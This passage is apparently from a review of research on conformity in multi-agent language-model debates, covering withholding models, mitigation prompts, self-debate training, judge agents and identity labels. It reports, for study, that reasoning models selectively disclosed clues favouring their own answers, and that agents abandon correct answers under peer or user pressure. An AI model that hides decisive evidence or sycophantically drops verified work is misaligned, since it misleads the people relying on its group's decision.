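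Now take a large group in which almost everyone is wrong. A correct agent that withholds may lose its answer, which costs the minority a fraction ca of its members per round. A correct agent that speaks sees disagreement on all sides, so it reconsiders with probability ρ and ends up wrong with probability 1 − r. Its statement also prompts wrong agents to reconsider, and on average converts ρr of them. The difference between the conversions won and lost is the net correction rate:

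γ = ρr − ρ(1 − r) = ρ(2r − 1).

The correct minority therefore grows in each round by a factor of about

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

It grows if this factor exceeds 1 and dies out if it is smaller. For positive γ, the two cases meet at the critical withholding rate:

c* = γ / (γ + a).

Mansuri and colleagues illustrate the model with a = 0.5, ρ = 1 and r = 0.8. Then γ is 0.6 and c* is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55.

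Suppose that a very large group contains 100 correct agents and that c is 0.3. Thirty of the correct agents withhold their answer, and 15 of those adopt the wrong one. The other 70 speak. Fourteen of them reconsider and switch to the wrong answer, but together the speakers persuade 56 wrong agents. The correct minority grows to 127 members, a growth factor of 1.27. If c is 0.7, 70 correct agents withhold their answer and 35 of those adopt the wrong one. Of the 30 who speak, 6 switch to the wrong answer, and the speakers persuade 24 wrong agents, so the minority shrinks to 83.

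These factors slightly overstate how fast the minority grows or shrinks, because they are calculated as if peers reacted to a statement at once. Agents in the model read the statements of the previous round. With that delay, the minority's size is multiplied each round by 1.18 at c = 0.3 and by 0.87 at c = 0.7. The delay does not change the critical rate.

Below c*, with γ positive, even a tiny correct minority eventually takes over. Above it, the group has two possible end states, and which one it reaches depends on the share of agents that start out correct. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) describes similar tipping points in groups of 32 agents that judge whether a claim is true.

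Withholding does lasting damage only when combined with internalization. If a is zero, silent dissenters keep their answers and c* is 1. If reconsidering is no better than a coin toss, γ is zero or less, and a small minority cannot grow even when everyone speaks. The tipping point also depends on agents seeing at least three peers, because when an agent sees only one, a single correct statement is already a majority.

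### Estimating the rates from real discussions

Mansuri and colleagues tested the model with nine language models in groups of four or five, over three rounds. In each round, agents published an answer and could disclose one of their private clues, but they did not argue freely. Each round also included a separate call in which they gave an answer that nobody else would see.

The estimate of c uses every round in which an agent's previous private answer differed from the majority it could see. If the agent then published the majority's answer, the round counted as withholding. If its private answer in that round also matched the majority's, the round counted as internalization too. Mansuri and colleagues estimated γ by comparing how often agents facing dissent moved from wrong to right with how often they moved from right to wrong. Their Bayesian method gives each task its own rates of withholding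 and internalization, so that many similar rounds from one task do not make the estimates look more precise than they are.

This count of withholding also includes an agent that read new evidence, changed its mind and said so, and a wrong agent that joined a correct majority for good reasons. A high estimate of c can therefore reflect persuasion as well as silence.

The main task was a hidden profile, a problem that a group can solve only by pooling facts its members hold separately. Five agents on a hiring panel compared two candidates, and the stronger candidate was the one with more positive findings overall. All five agents read a briefing with three positive findings about the weaker candidate and one about the stronger. Most agents' private notes did not reverse that lead. In each task, zero to three "informed" agents had enough extra findings to identify the stronger candidate on their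 own. The tasks were designed so that the opening vote was right only when three agents were informed, which was the case in a quarter of the tasks.

Mansuri and colleagues tested each model under three prompt conditions. In the first, they asked for honest answers and told the agents that "a lone correct dissent" was worth more than agreement. In the second, they added no instruction. In the third, they asked agents to defer to the emerging consensus and warned that the evaluation covered team cohesion as well as correctness.

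### Less withholding, larger gains

Withholding rose as the instructions put more pressure on agents to agree. The gain from discussion (final-vote accuracy minus opening-vote accuracy) fell as the estimated c rose above the estimated c*. The same pattern appeared on HiddenBench, a separate set of hidden-profile tasks, and on MedEInst, where agents diagnosed patients and could easily overlook one decisive finding. Gains were large on HiddenBench and small on MedEInst.

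The relation was unclear on MuSiQue, which requires agents to combine facts from several documents. Net correction was negative in every setting, so c* was zero and, under the model, a group could not recover from a wrong majority. The groups still improved slightly. Mansuri and colleagues point out that wrong answers to open questions differ from one another instead of agreeing, and that a disclosed document stays visible to everyone.

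The rates and the gains could have moved together only because they came from the same discussions, so Mansuri and colleagues estimated the rates on half of the tasks and measured the gains on the other half. The ranking of the settings stayed the same. Their model was worse at predicting how often groups recovered. It underestimated recoveries from a wrong opening majority, which happened when members revealed private clues. Its equations don't represent new evidence, so it leaves out an important way these groups corrected themselves.

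The formula for c* also describes a tiny minority in a very large group with unlimited rounds. In a group of five, the smallest minority is already 20%. Even if it grew by a factor of 1.18 per round, it would reach only about 33% after three rounds. The gap between c and c* is useful for ranking real groups, but it doesn't mark a sharp line between success and failure.

### What happened when the experimenters controlled withholding

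To test whether withholding causes the smaller gains it correlates with, Mansuri and colleagues recorded their predictions and then set c directly for four models. In one condition, the program replaced every public answer with the agent's private one, which makes c zero. In another, it used the majority answer the agent could see, which makes c one.

Forcing agents to repeat the majority answer nearly eliminated the gain, but this was almost inevitable because the score counts public answers, which the program kept at the existing majority. Publishing the private answers is the more informative test. It raised the gain for GPT-4o-mini but made little difference for the other three models, whose public and private answers already matched, leaving no hidden dissent to reveal.

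### Why reasoning reduced the gain

The models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer withheld less than the others. Their estimated c still stayed above c* under all three instructions, because their private answers also often moved to the majority. Mansuri and colleagues switched this reasoning off in five models and set it to the lowest available level in a sixth, Gemini 3.8 Flash. On the hiring task, the gain from discussion rose in all six. Net correction rose too, internalization fell or stayed level, and withholding showed no consistent change.

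Reasoning models also tended to share clues that supported their own answer and withhold those that pointed to the correct one. GPT-4o-mini disclosed sufficient evidence more often. It used that evidence less well, but still gained more from discussion than the reasoning models did.

The result shows that how well an agent solves problems alone is a poor predictor of whether it will help a group recover from an error. Reasoning is not necessarily a handicap on other tasks, though. The hiring task requires little more than counting, and its design prevents most agents from finding the answer alone. On a hard mathematics problem, an agent without reasoning might have nothing correct to contribute.

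### Private answers are not necessarily beliefs

The estimates depend on the answer a model gives when the prompt promises privacy. Mansuri and colleagues treat this answer as a measurement and do not claim that it reveals what the model believes. When they asked an agent for its public and private answers in a single reply, the private answer tended not to change, and rounds that had counted as internalization now counted as withholding alone. The estimate of c changed little, but the estimates of a and the reconsideration rates changed, and c* depends on them.

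γ also does not prove that dissent caused any agent to reconsider. In the hiring task, the agent that faces the most disagreement is usually the correct one, so the effects of dissent and accuracy are hard to separate. When Mansuri and colleagues shuffled the amount of dissent in the transcripts, reconsideration rose in proportion to dissent in only a minority of settings. They therefore interpret γ as the observed movement of answers toward the truth, whatever its cause.

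### What a remedy has to change

In the growth formula, agents that never change their answers have a = 0 and ρ = 0. That makes the growth factor exactly 1, so a correct minority never grows.

A mechanism can improve on this by lowering c, which makes correct dissent visible. This helps only if some agent still holds the correct answer and hearing it moves others toward the truth more often than away from it. When r is below one half, the correct side loses more agents than it gains through open disagreement, and making agents more willing to reconsider speeds up the loss. The alternative is to make agents who reconsider more likely to move toward the truth, through better checking or evidence they can verify. In Choi's model, agents withhold nothing, so only the second change can raise an agent's expected accuracy.

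## Does instructing or training agents to resist the majority work?

The easiest way to try to reduce conformity is to tell an agent in its prompt to trust its own judgment. Developers can also train a model to handle disagreement better, which takes more work but doesn't depend on the wording of each prompt. Either approach may help an agent resist peers who are wrong, but it may also make the agent less likely to listen to peers who are right. The agent becomes more accurate only if the first effect outweighs the second.

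### Peers with a track record

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, a test of conformity, and proposed two prompts to reduce conformity. BenchForm contains 3,299 multiple-choice questions, mostly on reasoning. The agent being tested answers last, after six peers whose answers the researchers wrote in advance. In the simplest versions, the peers are either all right or all wrong.

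Even without a remedy, the models that held out best against wrong peers tended to correct fewer of their own errors. Qwen2-7B kept only about 5% of its correct answers when its peers were wrong, but corrected 99% of its wrong answers when they were right. Qwen2-72B kept 71% and corrected 56%, while Llama3.1-70B kept 91% and corrected 12%. One exception was Llama3.1-405B, which resisted wrong peers about as well as Llama3.1-70B but corrected 29% of its errors.

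BenchForm also tests how an agent responds to peers who answer several earlier questions correctly and then get the last one wrong, or do the reverse. Nobody tells the agent which answers were right. Weng and colleagues measured how often the largest model in each of five series got a question wrong that it had answered correctly alone. On average, this happened 23.5% of the time when the peers were wrong and had answered no earlier questions, 31.3% when they were wrong after a run of correct answers, and 47.2% when they were right after a run of wrong answers.

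In that last case, the agent moved away from an answer it had shared with its peers, and Willis and Hollander treated this change as a sign of anti-conformity. But the experiment has no control for a misleading history, so it cannot rule out that the wrong answers in the prompt confused the models.

Weng and colleagues proposed two prompts, one giving the agent a more independent persona and the other instructing it to reflect before answering. A later study tested adapted versions of both, including in cases where the agent's peers were right.

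### Six methods, one test

Zafar Hussain and Kristoffer Nielbo compared six methods in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*. They used 23 open-weight models, released between 2023 and 2026, with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model first answered every question alone. They then measured its resistance on the questions it got right and its receptivity on the questions it got wrong.

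In the second step, the prompt included messages attributed to four other assistants, who all gave the same answer without reasoning, for example "I believe it is A." The questions came from MMLU, the science test GPQA, and SimpleQA, which asks for short facts and offers no answer options. When the peers were wrong, models without a remedy adopted the wrong answer on 22.8% of the MMLU questions they had first answered correctly, 54.8% on GPQA and 71.0% on SimpleQA.

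The full experiment had 19 conditions. Seven of them varied the peers without a remedy, and the other twelve tested each of these methods against both wrong and right peers:

- Devil's advocate: one of the four peers gives a different answer from the other three, and that answer is also wrong.
- Question distillation: the prompt tells the agent to focus on the question and the facts, and to ignore how the others framed their answers.
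- Empowered persona: the prompt describes the agent as "a confident, independent expert" who does not defer to others just because they agree.
- Reflection: the prompt asks the agent to "reconsider the question carefully on its own merits."
- Anchored reconsideration: the agent should decide on the merits, and switch only if it can name a specific reason why its peers are right and it is wrong.
- Reasoning first: the agent works through the question step by step before it answers.

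Zhu, Zhang and colleagues proposed the devil's advocate and question distillation in *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024). The persona and reflection prompts adapt those of Weng and colleagues. Hussain and Nielbo designed the remaining two.

Every method required an immediate answer, except the one that had agents reason first. On multiple-choice questions, the program limited nearly all models to a single letter, so an agent told to "reconsider the question carefully" could not write out its reconsideration. The original versions of reflection and question distillation took more than one turn and might have performed differently.

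### What resistance costs

The table shows how each method changed average resistance and receptivity, in percentage points, compared with the same test without a remedy.

| Method | MMLU resistance | MMLU receptivity | GPQA resistance | GPQA receptivity | SimpleQA resistance | SimpleQA receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 | +0.1 | −1.0 |
| Question distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 | +3.9 | −5.4 | +1.8 | −0.5 |
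| Empowered persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | +8.0 | −10.8 | +5.4 | −6.4 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 | +10.0 | −8.0 |
| Anchored reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 | +5.1 | −5.6 |
| Reasoning first | +2.6 | +2.2 | +4.7 | −10.0 | +5.9 | −7.3 |

Reflection raised resistance the most, but it also caused the largest loss of receptivity. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the agent is right when it disagrees with the group. Let A be the number of questions on which the agent is right and its peers are unanimously wrong, and B the number on which the agent is wrong and its peers are unanimously right. With the MMLU figures, reflection changes the agent's number of correct answers by

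0.079A − 0.153B.

This is positive only if A is more than about 1.9 times B, so the agent must be right in roughly two thirds of these disagreements. If it is right in only half of 100 disagreements, reflection saves about four correct answers but prevents about eight corrections. The break-even ratio of A to B on MMLU is about 1.1 for question distillation, 2.1 for the persona and 2.2 for anchored reconsideration. On SimpleQA, the break-even ratio for reflection is only 0.8.

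An agent that disagrees with four competent peers is seldom right that often. In the earlier example, five independent agents are each right 70% of the time on two-way questions. A given agent is right against four wrong peers on 0.6% of questions, and wrong against four right peers on 7.2%. Reflection would then preserve about one of the agent's correct answers and prevent about 24 corrections in every 2,200 questions. Under these assumptions, the ratio of the first kind of disagreement to the second reaches 1.9 only if each agent is right less than about 45% of the time.

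Real agents often share the same mistakes, so groups are unanimously wrong more often than this calculation suggests. Adversaries like those in Huang and colleagues' experiment can have the same effect. Telling agents to resist the majority is easier to justify in groups with shared mistakes or adversaries than among honest, competent agents.

The calculation counts one agent's correct answers, which don't necessarily change the group's answer. If four of five agents agree, their answer wins the vote whatever the fifth answers. Resisting the majority helps the group only if the dissenter later persuades others or if the decision rule can select a single agent's answer over the majority's.

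### Why the methods fall on one line

Hussain and Nielbo plotted each method's average resistance against its average receptivity. The results for no remedy and for the five methods that required an immediate answer fell close to a straight line. The line accounts for 80% to 90% of the variation in resistance, depending on the question set. On this line, each additional point of resistance comes with a loss of about two points of receptivity on MMLU and about one on SimpleQA.

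In a simple model that helps explain the trade-off, an agent keeps its first answer if its confidence in it is above a threshold. The agent is usually more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones, so it keeps a larger share of the correct ones. Telling it to stand firm lowers the threshold, so it keeps more of both. To keep more correct answers without also keeping more wrong ones, it would need a better way to tell them apart.

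The unmodified models could distinguish to some extent between answers they should keep and answers they should change, but they were much worse at this on harder question sets. If an agent kept answers at random, its resistance and receptivity would add up to no more than 100%. The models' average sum was about 135% on MMLU, but only 111% on GPQA and 112% on SimpleQA, which are harder.

The single line hides some differences between methods. Question distillation lost 5.8 points of receptivity on MMLU (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 8.2), while the interval for reflection's loss was 11.6 to 19.1. Their intervals for the gain in resistance overlapped. Question distillation therefore had the best trade-off of the five immediate-answer methods on MMLU, although it still lost more receptivity than it gained in resistance.

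Hussain and Nielbo designed anchored reconsideration to avoid favoring either side, but its results still fell on the line. Their test gave it little chance to do better. The peers offered no reasons, so an agent that followed the instruction literally had no grounds for changing its answer. If the peers had explained their reasoning, the instruction might have made the agent more selective, though this would still have depended on the agent's ability to recognize a sound argument.

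Several other features of the experiment limit how far the result generalizes. Each method was tested with only one wording, and the agents answered once without further discussion. There was no neutral instruction as a control, so the experiment can't show how much of each effect came from simply adding a sentence to the prompt. Models above 70 billion parameters may behave differently, though size did not predict conformity within the range tested. The models also differed from one another far more than the methods did. When all peers gave the same wrong answer, Yi-1.5-34B-Chat changed 1.8% of its correct answers on MMLU, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat changed 83.7%.

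### Which dissenters help?

Another method adds a dissenting peer, called a devil's advocate, instead of changing the agent's instructions. The idea comes from the psychologist Irving Janis, who argued in 1972 that assigning someone to dissent can reduce conformity in a group. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues added a peer that gave a different wrong answer from the majority's, and reported that this significantly reduced conformity on MMLU for the models that conformed most, such as Gemma2 and Llama3.

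In Hussain and Nielbo's larger group of models, the average gain in resistance on MMLU was small enough to be due to chance, and resistance fell in 14 of the 23 models. A correct dissenter had a much clearer effect, reducing the share of correct answers lost to the majority from 22.8% to 15.3% on MMLU and from 71.0% to 54.9% on SimpleQA.

In both cases, three peers gave the same wrong answer and the fourth broke their unanimity. The correct dissenter gave the same answer as the agent, but the devil's advocate gave the agent another answer to reject. Hussain and Nielbo note a similar result in people. Allen and Levine found in 1969 that a partner who gave the subject's own answer lowered conformity on every type of question, whereas a dissenter with a more extreme answer lowered it only on some.

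An ally could also make a mistaken agent less likely to correct itself. Hussain and Nielbo did not test this, but the GPT-4o agents in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* corrected their errors less often when a peer shared them. A designer who doesn't know the correct answer can't ensure that an added dissenter will support an agent that is correct.

These experiments do not test whether sincere dissent works better than assigned dissent. The prompt never told the agent that a dissenter was playing a role, so both dissenters would have seemed equally sincere to the agent.

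More forceful wording does not seem to make a peer more persuasive, either. When the four wrong peers each claimed to be "absolutely certain," they overturned 18.6% of correct MMLU answers, compared with 22.8% when they stated the answer plainly. The effect was similar on the other two question sets.

### Mixing agreeable and combative agents

Scripted peers cannot respond to the agent. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) studied disagreement in live debates, using eight prompts that made agents more or less agreeable. They ranged from a "peacemaker", which puts harmony above accuracy, to a "troublemaker", which reasons independently and is willing to disagree. The researchers ran five-round debates with every pairing of these prompts, using Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B, or one of each.

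The prompts made little difference when both agents were copies of the same model. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, two Qwen agents were right 83.6% of the time with no special prompt. With the prompts, their accuracy ranged from 82.0%, when both were peacemakers, to 83.9% for the best pairing. That gain of about a quarter of a point could easily be due to chance, because the best pairing was picked from so many tested on the same questions.

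Debates between the two different models were more sensitive to the prompts. Their accuracy on CommonsenseQA ranged from 79.0% to 82.1%, compared with 81.0% without special prompts. On MMLU-Pro, the best and worst pairings differed by 5.9 points.

Yao and colleagues recommend combining peacemakers and troublemakers, because the best groups were less agreeable overall but did not always consist of the most combative agents. The evidence for a mixture is weak, since the best pairing of different models on CommonsenseQA was two troublemakers. Even that pairing did worse than Qwen alone, which answered 85.5% correctly. The results more clearly support avoiding pairs of very agreeable agents than using any particular mixture.

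Adding a judge to choose between the agents' answers helped more than changing their personalities. It raised the accuracy of two Qwen agents on CommonsenseQA from 83.6% to 86.7%, and the judge's agreeableness made little difference. When two agents still disagree, there is no majority answer, which may explain part of the judge's advantage. With only two agents, these debates test how readily agents give way to each other rather than how they respond to a majority.

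### When reasoning raises both rates

In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, only the reasoning-first condition rose above the line, and only on MMLU. Averaged over all MMLU subjects, it raised resistance by 2.6 points and receptivity by 2.2, though either change could have been due to chance. The effect was larger when Hussain and Nielbo separated subjects in which a model can usually work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, from those that depend mostly on recall, such as history and law.

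In the 20 subjects of the first kind, resistance rose from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. Neither changed much in the 37 recall subjects. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects this way after seeing a pattern in the results, which could have influenced the division. However, a rater who knew only the rule classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

In the cube problem, reasoning can help an agent resist a wrong majority or join a correct one. An agent that multiplies the three sums and gets 1001 has reason to keep its answer of 31, even if four peers say 18. An agent that first answered 18 may find the missing 13 when it repeats the calculation, and then agree with four peers who say 31. In both cases, the calculation gives the agent evidence that doesn't depend on how many peers hold an answer.

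Reasoning had a different effect when the models could not reliably find the answer. On GPQA, where they averaged 36.9% accuracy when answering alone, reasoning raised resistance by 4.7 points but lowered receptivity by 10.0 points. A mistaken derivation can make an agent more attached to a wrong answer. The trade-off was similar on SimpleQA, where agents have almost nothing to derive.

The MMLU experiment also lacked a control in which agents reasoned alone. The models gave their first answers without reasoning, and those answers determined which questions measured resistance and which measured receptivity. A model that then reasons would correct some of its errors even without peers. Although the agent becomes more accurate, some of the gain in receptivity may therefore come from better problem-solving rather than better use of its peers' answers.

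Hussain and Nielbo recommend that agents work out an answer before they see their peers' answers. In their own experiment, agents saw their peers' answers first. The recommended order seems safer, since Batra and colleagues found that agents often settle on a new answer before they write any reasoning.

### Why reasoning hurt in the hiring task

The finding appears to conflict with the experiments of Mansuri and colleagues, in which turning off or reducing reasoning increased the gain from discussion in all six models tested on the hiring task. The main difference is that an MMLU mathematics question gives the agent everything it needs, while most agents in the hiring task had only a misleading part of the evidence. Careful reasoning therefore usually brings an agent closer to the correct answer on the mathematics questions, but it supported the wrong candidate in the hiring task.

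GPQA lies between the two. Its questions contain the necessary information, but the models often failed to use it, and reasoning made them less receptive. In both GPQA and the hiring task, an agent can reason its way to a wrong answer and then have more reason to defend it.

The studies also measured different things, as Hussain and Nielbo tested whether one agent changed its answer when given claims without explanations, while Mansuri and colleagues measured how much a whole group improved. The reasoning models shared clues selectively, which could harm a group without showing up in a test of a single agent.

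Neither study varied both reasoning and the distribution of facts. A direct test would give the same agents the same problem, once with all the facts and once with the facts divided among them. If the explanation above is right, reasoning should help in the first version and help less, or even hurt, in the second.

### Training on the model's own disagreements

An instruction to resist applies equally to right and wrong peers, but training can reward the agent for responding to them differently. Liu and colleagues do this with self-debate training. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's responses and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The procedure for each mathematics problem has four steps:

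1. The model writes eight solutions, and the program gives each a score of +1 if its final answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong.
2. The program selects two of the solutions and presents one as the model's earlier answer and the other as another agent's.
3. The model has to identify where the solutions conflict, criticize the mistakes, and either defend its earlier answer or switch.
4. The program scores the new final answer by the same rule, whether or not the model switched.

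In the most successful version, the two solutions contain the model's two most common answers in random order. If one of these answers is correct, it is equally likely to appear as the model's own or the other agent's. A model that always defended its answer would therefore do no better than one that always switched. To score higher, the model has to judge the solutions, so the training rewards the private critique in Liu and colleagues' equations.

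They compared this training with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems, then tested groups of five agents on four sets of competition-style problems. The table gives the average accuracy of a vote on the first answers and of a vote after one round of debate.

| Model and training | Vote on first answers | Vote after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary | 32.8% | 33.6% |
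| Qwen2.5-3B, self-debate | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, ordinary | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, self-debate | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, ordinary | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, self-debate | 56.7% | 61.6% |

Self-debate training improved the first answers as well as the debate. For the largest model, it turned a small loss from debate into a gain of 4.9 points. The added computation does not seem to explain the result, because a shorter run with Qwen3-4B-Base that used fewer resources than ordinary training still reached 55.8% after debate.

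Liu and colleagues also found that, on average, Qwen3-4B-Base's changes from wrong to correct rose from 5.3% to 9.4%, while its changes from correct to wrong fell from 3.3% to 2.2%. These figures appear to be shares of all answers. On the AMC 2023 competition problems, they imply that resistance rose from about 95% to 98% and receptivity from about 30% to 56%. This estimate is rough because it combines the changes with accuracy figures from separate runs.

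This is better evidence than a fall in conformity alone, since the agents met both right and wrong peers. Liu and colleagues did not test how the agents would respond to a unanimous wrong group. They also did not compare these agents with ones that reconsidered alone, so some of the additional corrections might have occurred without peers.

The direct evidence that training improved the agents' critiques is modest. Another language model rated the critiques on a nine-point scale, and the average rose from 3.2 to 3.7. The score for correctness, which was part of that rating, rose from 0.78 to only 0.88 out of 3. Training seems to have improved the agents' final decisions more than their ability to explain what was wrong.

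The trained agents could still follow a bad argument. In one debate, they had to simplify (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k), which gives 2k + 2. One agent went on to give the coefficient of k, 2, as its answer, and more agents adopted this answer as the debate continued. Liu and colleagues suggest that long mistaken solutions can dominate what agents read. Debate lowered the trained Qwen3-4B-Base group's accuracy on MATH500, the problem set this example comes from, by 1.1 points, compared with 3.8 points after ordinary training.

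Self-debate training also helped some groups that mixed different models. A group of three Qwen3-4B-Base agents and two Qwen2.5-3B agents gained 5.0 points from debate after this training, twice as much as after ordinary training. The benefit was less clear outside mathematics. On four other question sets, including commonsense and medicine, debate lowered average accuracy by 1.2 points after ordinary training and raised it by 0.2 points after self-debate training.

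### Training one agent to judge the answers

A developer can instead leave the peers unchanged and train a single agent to make the group's decision. *AgentCDM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to read several independent answers and produce a final one. Its method comes from the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a procedure Richards Heuer described for intelligence analysts.

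The agent lists the possible answers and the available evidence, then marks each piece of evidence as consistent, inconsistent or irrelevant for each answer. It checks these judgments for bias, provisionally chooses the answer with the least evidence against it, and looks for weaknesses in that choice. In the cube problem, three agents might repeat the same argument for 18, but the missing 13 is evidence against that answer. The procedure should favor 31, even though fewer agents chose it.

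The first stage of training rewarded the model for answering correctly, using the required format and following the procedure. The second stage gradually replaced the detailed instructions with shorter ones and rewarded reasoning that was similar to the procedure, even if it didn't match exactly. Both stages seem to matter, since the full training reached 65.2% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 49.4% for the first stage alone and 52.1% for the second alone.

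The procedure helped much less as a prompt. When a model used it to decide among its own answers without further training, average accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 48.0%, about the same as with a single answer or a vote. GPT-4 scored 64.2% with the prompt, compared with 71.2% when it was simply asked to make a decision.

Better judgment of other agents' answers may not account for most of the large gain from training. On MMLU-Pro, the trained agent scored 61.8% when it read answers from Mistral-7B, which was right 32.5% of the time by itself. It scored 71.0% with answers from GPT-4, which was right 69.0% of the time. The agent's accuracy was only 9.2 points higher with answers from a model that was 36.5 points more accurate, so it may have solved many questions without their help. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues do not report how well it did without other agents' answers.

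They also do not separate cases in which most of the answers were right from those in which most were wrong. Higher overall accuracy could therefore mean that the agent overruled wrong majorities, preserved correct ones, or answered more questions by itself. One result suggests that it remained vulnerable to wrong majorities, since reading more answers helped when they came from GPT-4 but lowered accuracy when they came from weaker models such as Mistral-7B. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to the extra noise from poor answers, but the trained agent may also have given weight to how many of those answers agreed.

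## Does it help to change what agents see of their peers?

Instructions and training change how an agent responds to its peers' answers. A designer can also leave the agent unchanged and control when it reads those answers, what it learns about their authors, and which answers it sees.

### Answering before reading

In the debates described so far, every agent answers alone before reading the others' answers. In other discussions, agents speak in turn, so all but the first read an answer before giving their own. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) studied such discussions among three Llama 3 agents with different expert roles in *Voting or Consensus?*. Later speakers often just improved the first agent's answer instead of drawing on their own expertise.

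Kaesberg and colleagues tested two changes. In All-Agents Drafting, every agent writes its own solution in the first round, and then the discussion proceeds as usual. Collective Improvement begins the same way, but the agents don't converse afterwards. In each later round, they see only the solutions from the previous round.

Kaesberg and colleagues tested the agents on StrategyQA, whose questions take several unstated steps to answer (one asks whether Aristotle used a laptop). They also tried prompting agents to be critical and, separately, having them share their reasoning but not their final solutions. The table gives the average accuracy and the average similarity of the agents' final answers, where a similarity of 1 means identical in meaning.

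| Arrangement | Answer similarity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 0.888 | 58.3% |
| All-Agents Drafting | 0.870 | 62.8% |
| Collective Improvement | 0.845 | 65.7% |
| Critical prompt | 0.843 | 59.4% |
| Reasoning without solutions | 0.916 | 51.9% |

The reported gains are 7.4 points for Collective Improvement and 3.3 for All-Agents Drafting, although the table's averages imply that the second gain is 4.5. Kaesberg and colleagues attribute the gains to more varied answers. Variety can't be the whole explanation, because the critical prompt produced the most varied answers but added only 1.1 points.

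Hiding the solutions was meant to stop agents from agreeing with one another's conclusions, but their answers became more alike and less accurate. This fits the finding in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* that a peer's reasoning sways an agent more than an answer alone does.

Drafting first removes a weakness that only turn-taking discussions have, so it wouldn't help a debate that already starts with separate answers. The comparison also uses an ordinary discussion as the baseline rather than a vote on the first drafts. Because the comparison measures only final accuracy, it can't show whether the agents kept more correct answers, corrected more wrong ones, or both.

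### Recording the evidence before a challenge

An agent that has drafted an answer may still discount it after reading an objection. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) has the agent write a private record before it reads any feedback. The feedback came from users, not peers, but the difficulty is similar because the agent has to keep work it has checked while staying open to real corrections.

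The record lists the agent's main claims, the evidence for each one (such as a passing test), and its confidence in each on a scale from 0 to 1. It also lists the options that the agent has ruled out. When the feedback arrives, the agent works out which claims it concerns and follows one of four rules:

- If its confidence is at least 0.5 and the complaint is vague, it keeps the work and asks which case failed.
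- If its confidence is at least 0.5 and the complaint is specific, it checks the reported problem and revises only if the check finds an error.
- If its confidence is below 0.5 and the complaint is vague, it asks a question before editing.
- If its confidence is below 0.5 and the complaint is specific, it fixes that claim and leaves the rest alone.

Bui tested the method on five Gemini models. When the models reviewed software patches and received mistaken criticism, they broke between 8.9% and 28.4% of the requirements that had been working. When they wrote the record before reading the criticism, no model broke more than 0.3%. Writing the same record afterward gave very little of this benefit, so the timing matters more than the extra text.

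On difficult exam questions, the record also raised final accuracy for some models. Gemini 3.5 Flash abandoned 66.2% of its challenged correct answers without the record and 22.5% with it, and its accuracy rose from 32.5% to 48.8%. Gemini 3.8 Flash also abandoned fewer of these answers with the record, 6.2% instead of 20.0%, but its accuracy stayed at 58.8%. If the abandonment and accuracy figures cover the same questions, it must also have corrected fewer of its wrong answers. If half of its first answers were correct, as in a balanced question set that Bui built, its correction rate would have fallen from about 38% to 24%.

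Bui reports that telling an agent to be stubborn protected correct answers only by making it reject valid hints, and that the record avoids this trade-off. On the exam questions, the record seems to have reduced the trade-off but not removed it. The method might work differently among peers, who often present a full competing derivation rather than just a complaint.

### Hiding who gave each answer

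After the first round, an ordinary debate prompt labels one answer as the agent's own and the others as its peers'. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, extended their head-counting model to include the effect of these labels. The agent adds a weight of w_self for its own response and w_peer for each peer's, whereas in the original model it added one unit for every response.

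Suppose that the agent and its only peer disagree. Let C be the probability that the agent's next answer is the peer's, and O the probability that it repeats its own. Then

C − O = [(α_peer − α_own) + (w_peer − w_self)] / S,

where α_peer and α_own are the weights that the agent already gave to the two answers, and S is its total weight after the update. The first difference reflects what the agent believed beforehand, and the second reflects only who gave the answers.

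The agent in the cube example starts with a weight of 2 on its own answer, 31, and 1 on its peer's answer, 18. If it adds 0.5 for its own response and 1.5 for its peer's, both answers have a weight of 2.5 and it is equally likely to give either. If it can't tell which response is its own and adds 1 for each, the weights become 3 and 2, and it answers 31 with 60% probability.

Choi and colleagues removed the labels by presenting the agent's answer and its peer's in random order, as the opinions of two unnamed agents. They call the resulting fall in C − O the Identity Bias Coefficient. It is positive if the labels made the agent favor its peer and negative if they made it favor itself. The coefficient was positive in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set. Both exceptions came from Mistral-7B, which favored its own answers on school mathematics.

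On medical questions, Qwen2.5-32B adopted a disagreeing peer's answer 80.0% of the time with labels and 51.2% without them. In another debate with labels, a Llama-3.1-8B agent correctly attributed a baby's diarrhea to a temporary lactase deficiency, then cited the other agent's opinion and switched to fructose intolerance. Without labels, it kept the correct diagnosis.

These results concern conformity, and the model gives no reason to expect that anonymity alone makes a group more accurate. Copies of one language model are equally likely to be right, so an agent's expected belief is the same whether it gives more weight to a peer's answer or to its own. Any gain in accuracy must come from agents reading the arguments more carefully once the labels are gone.

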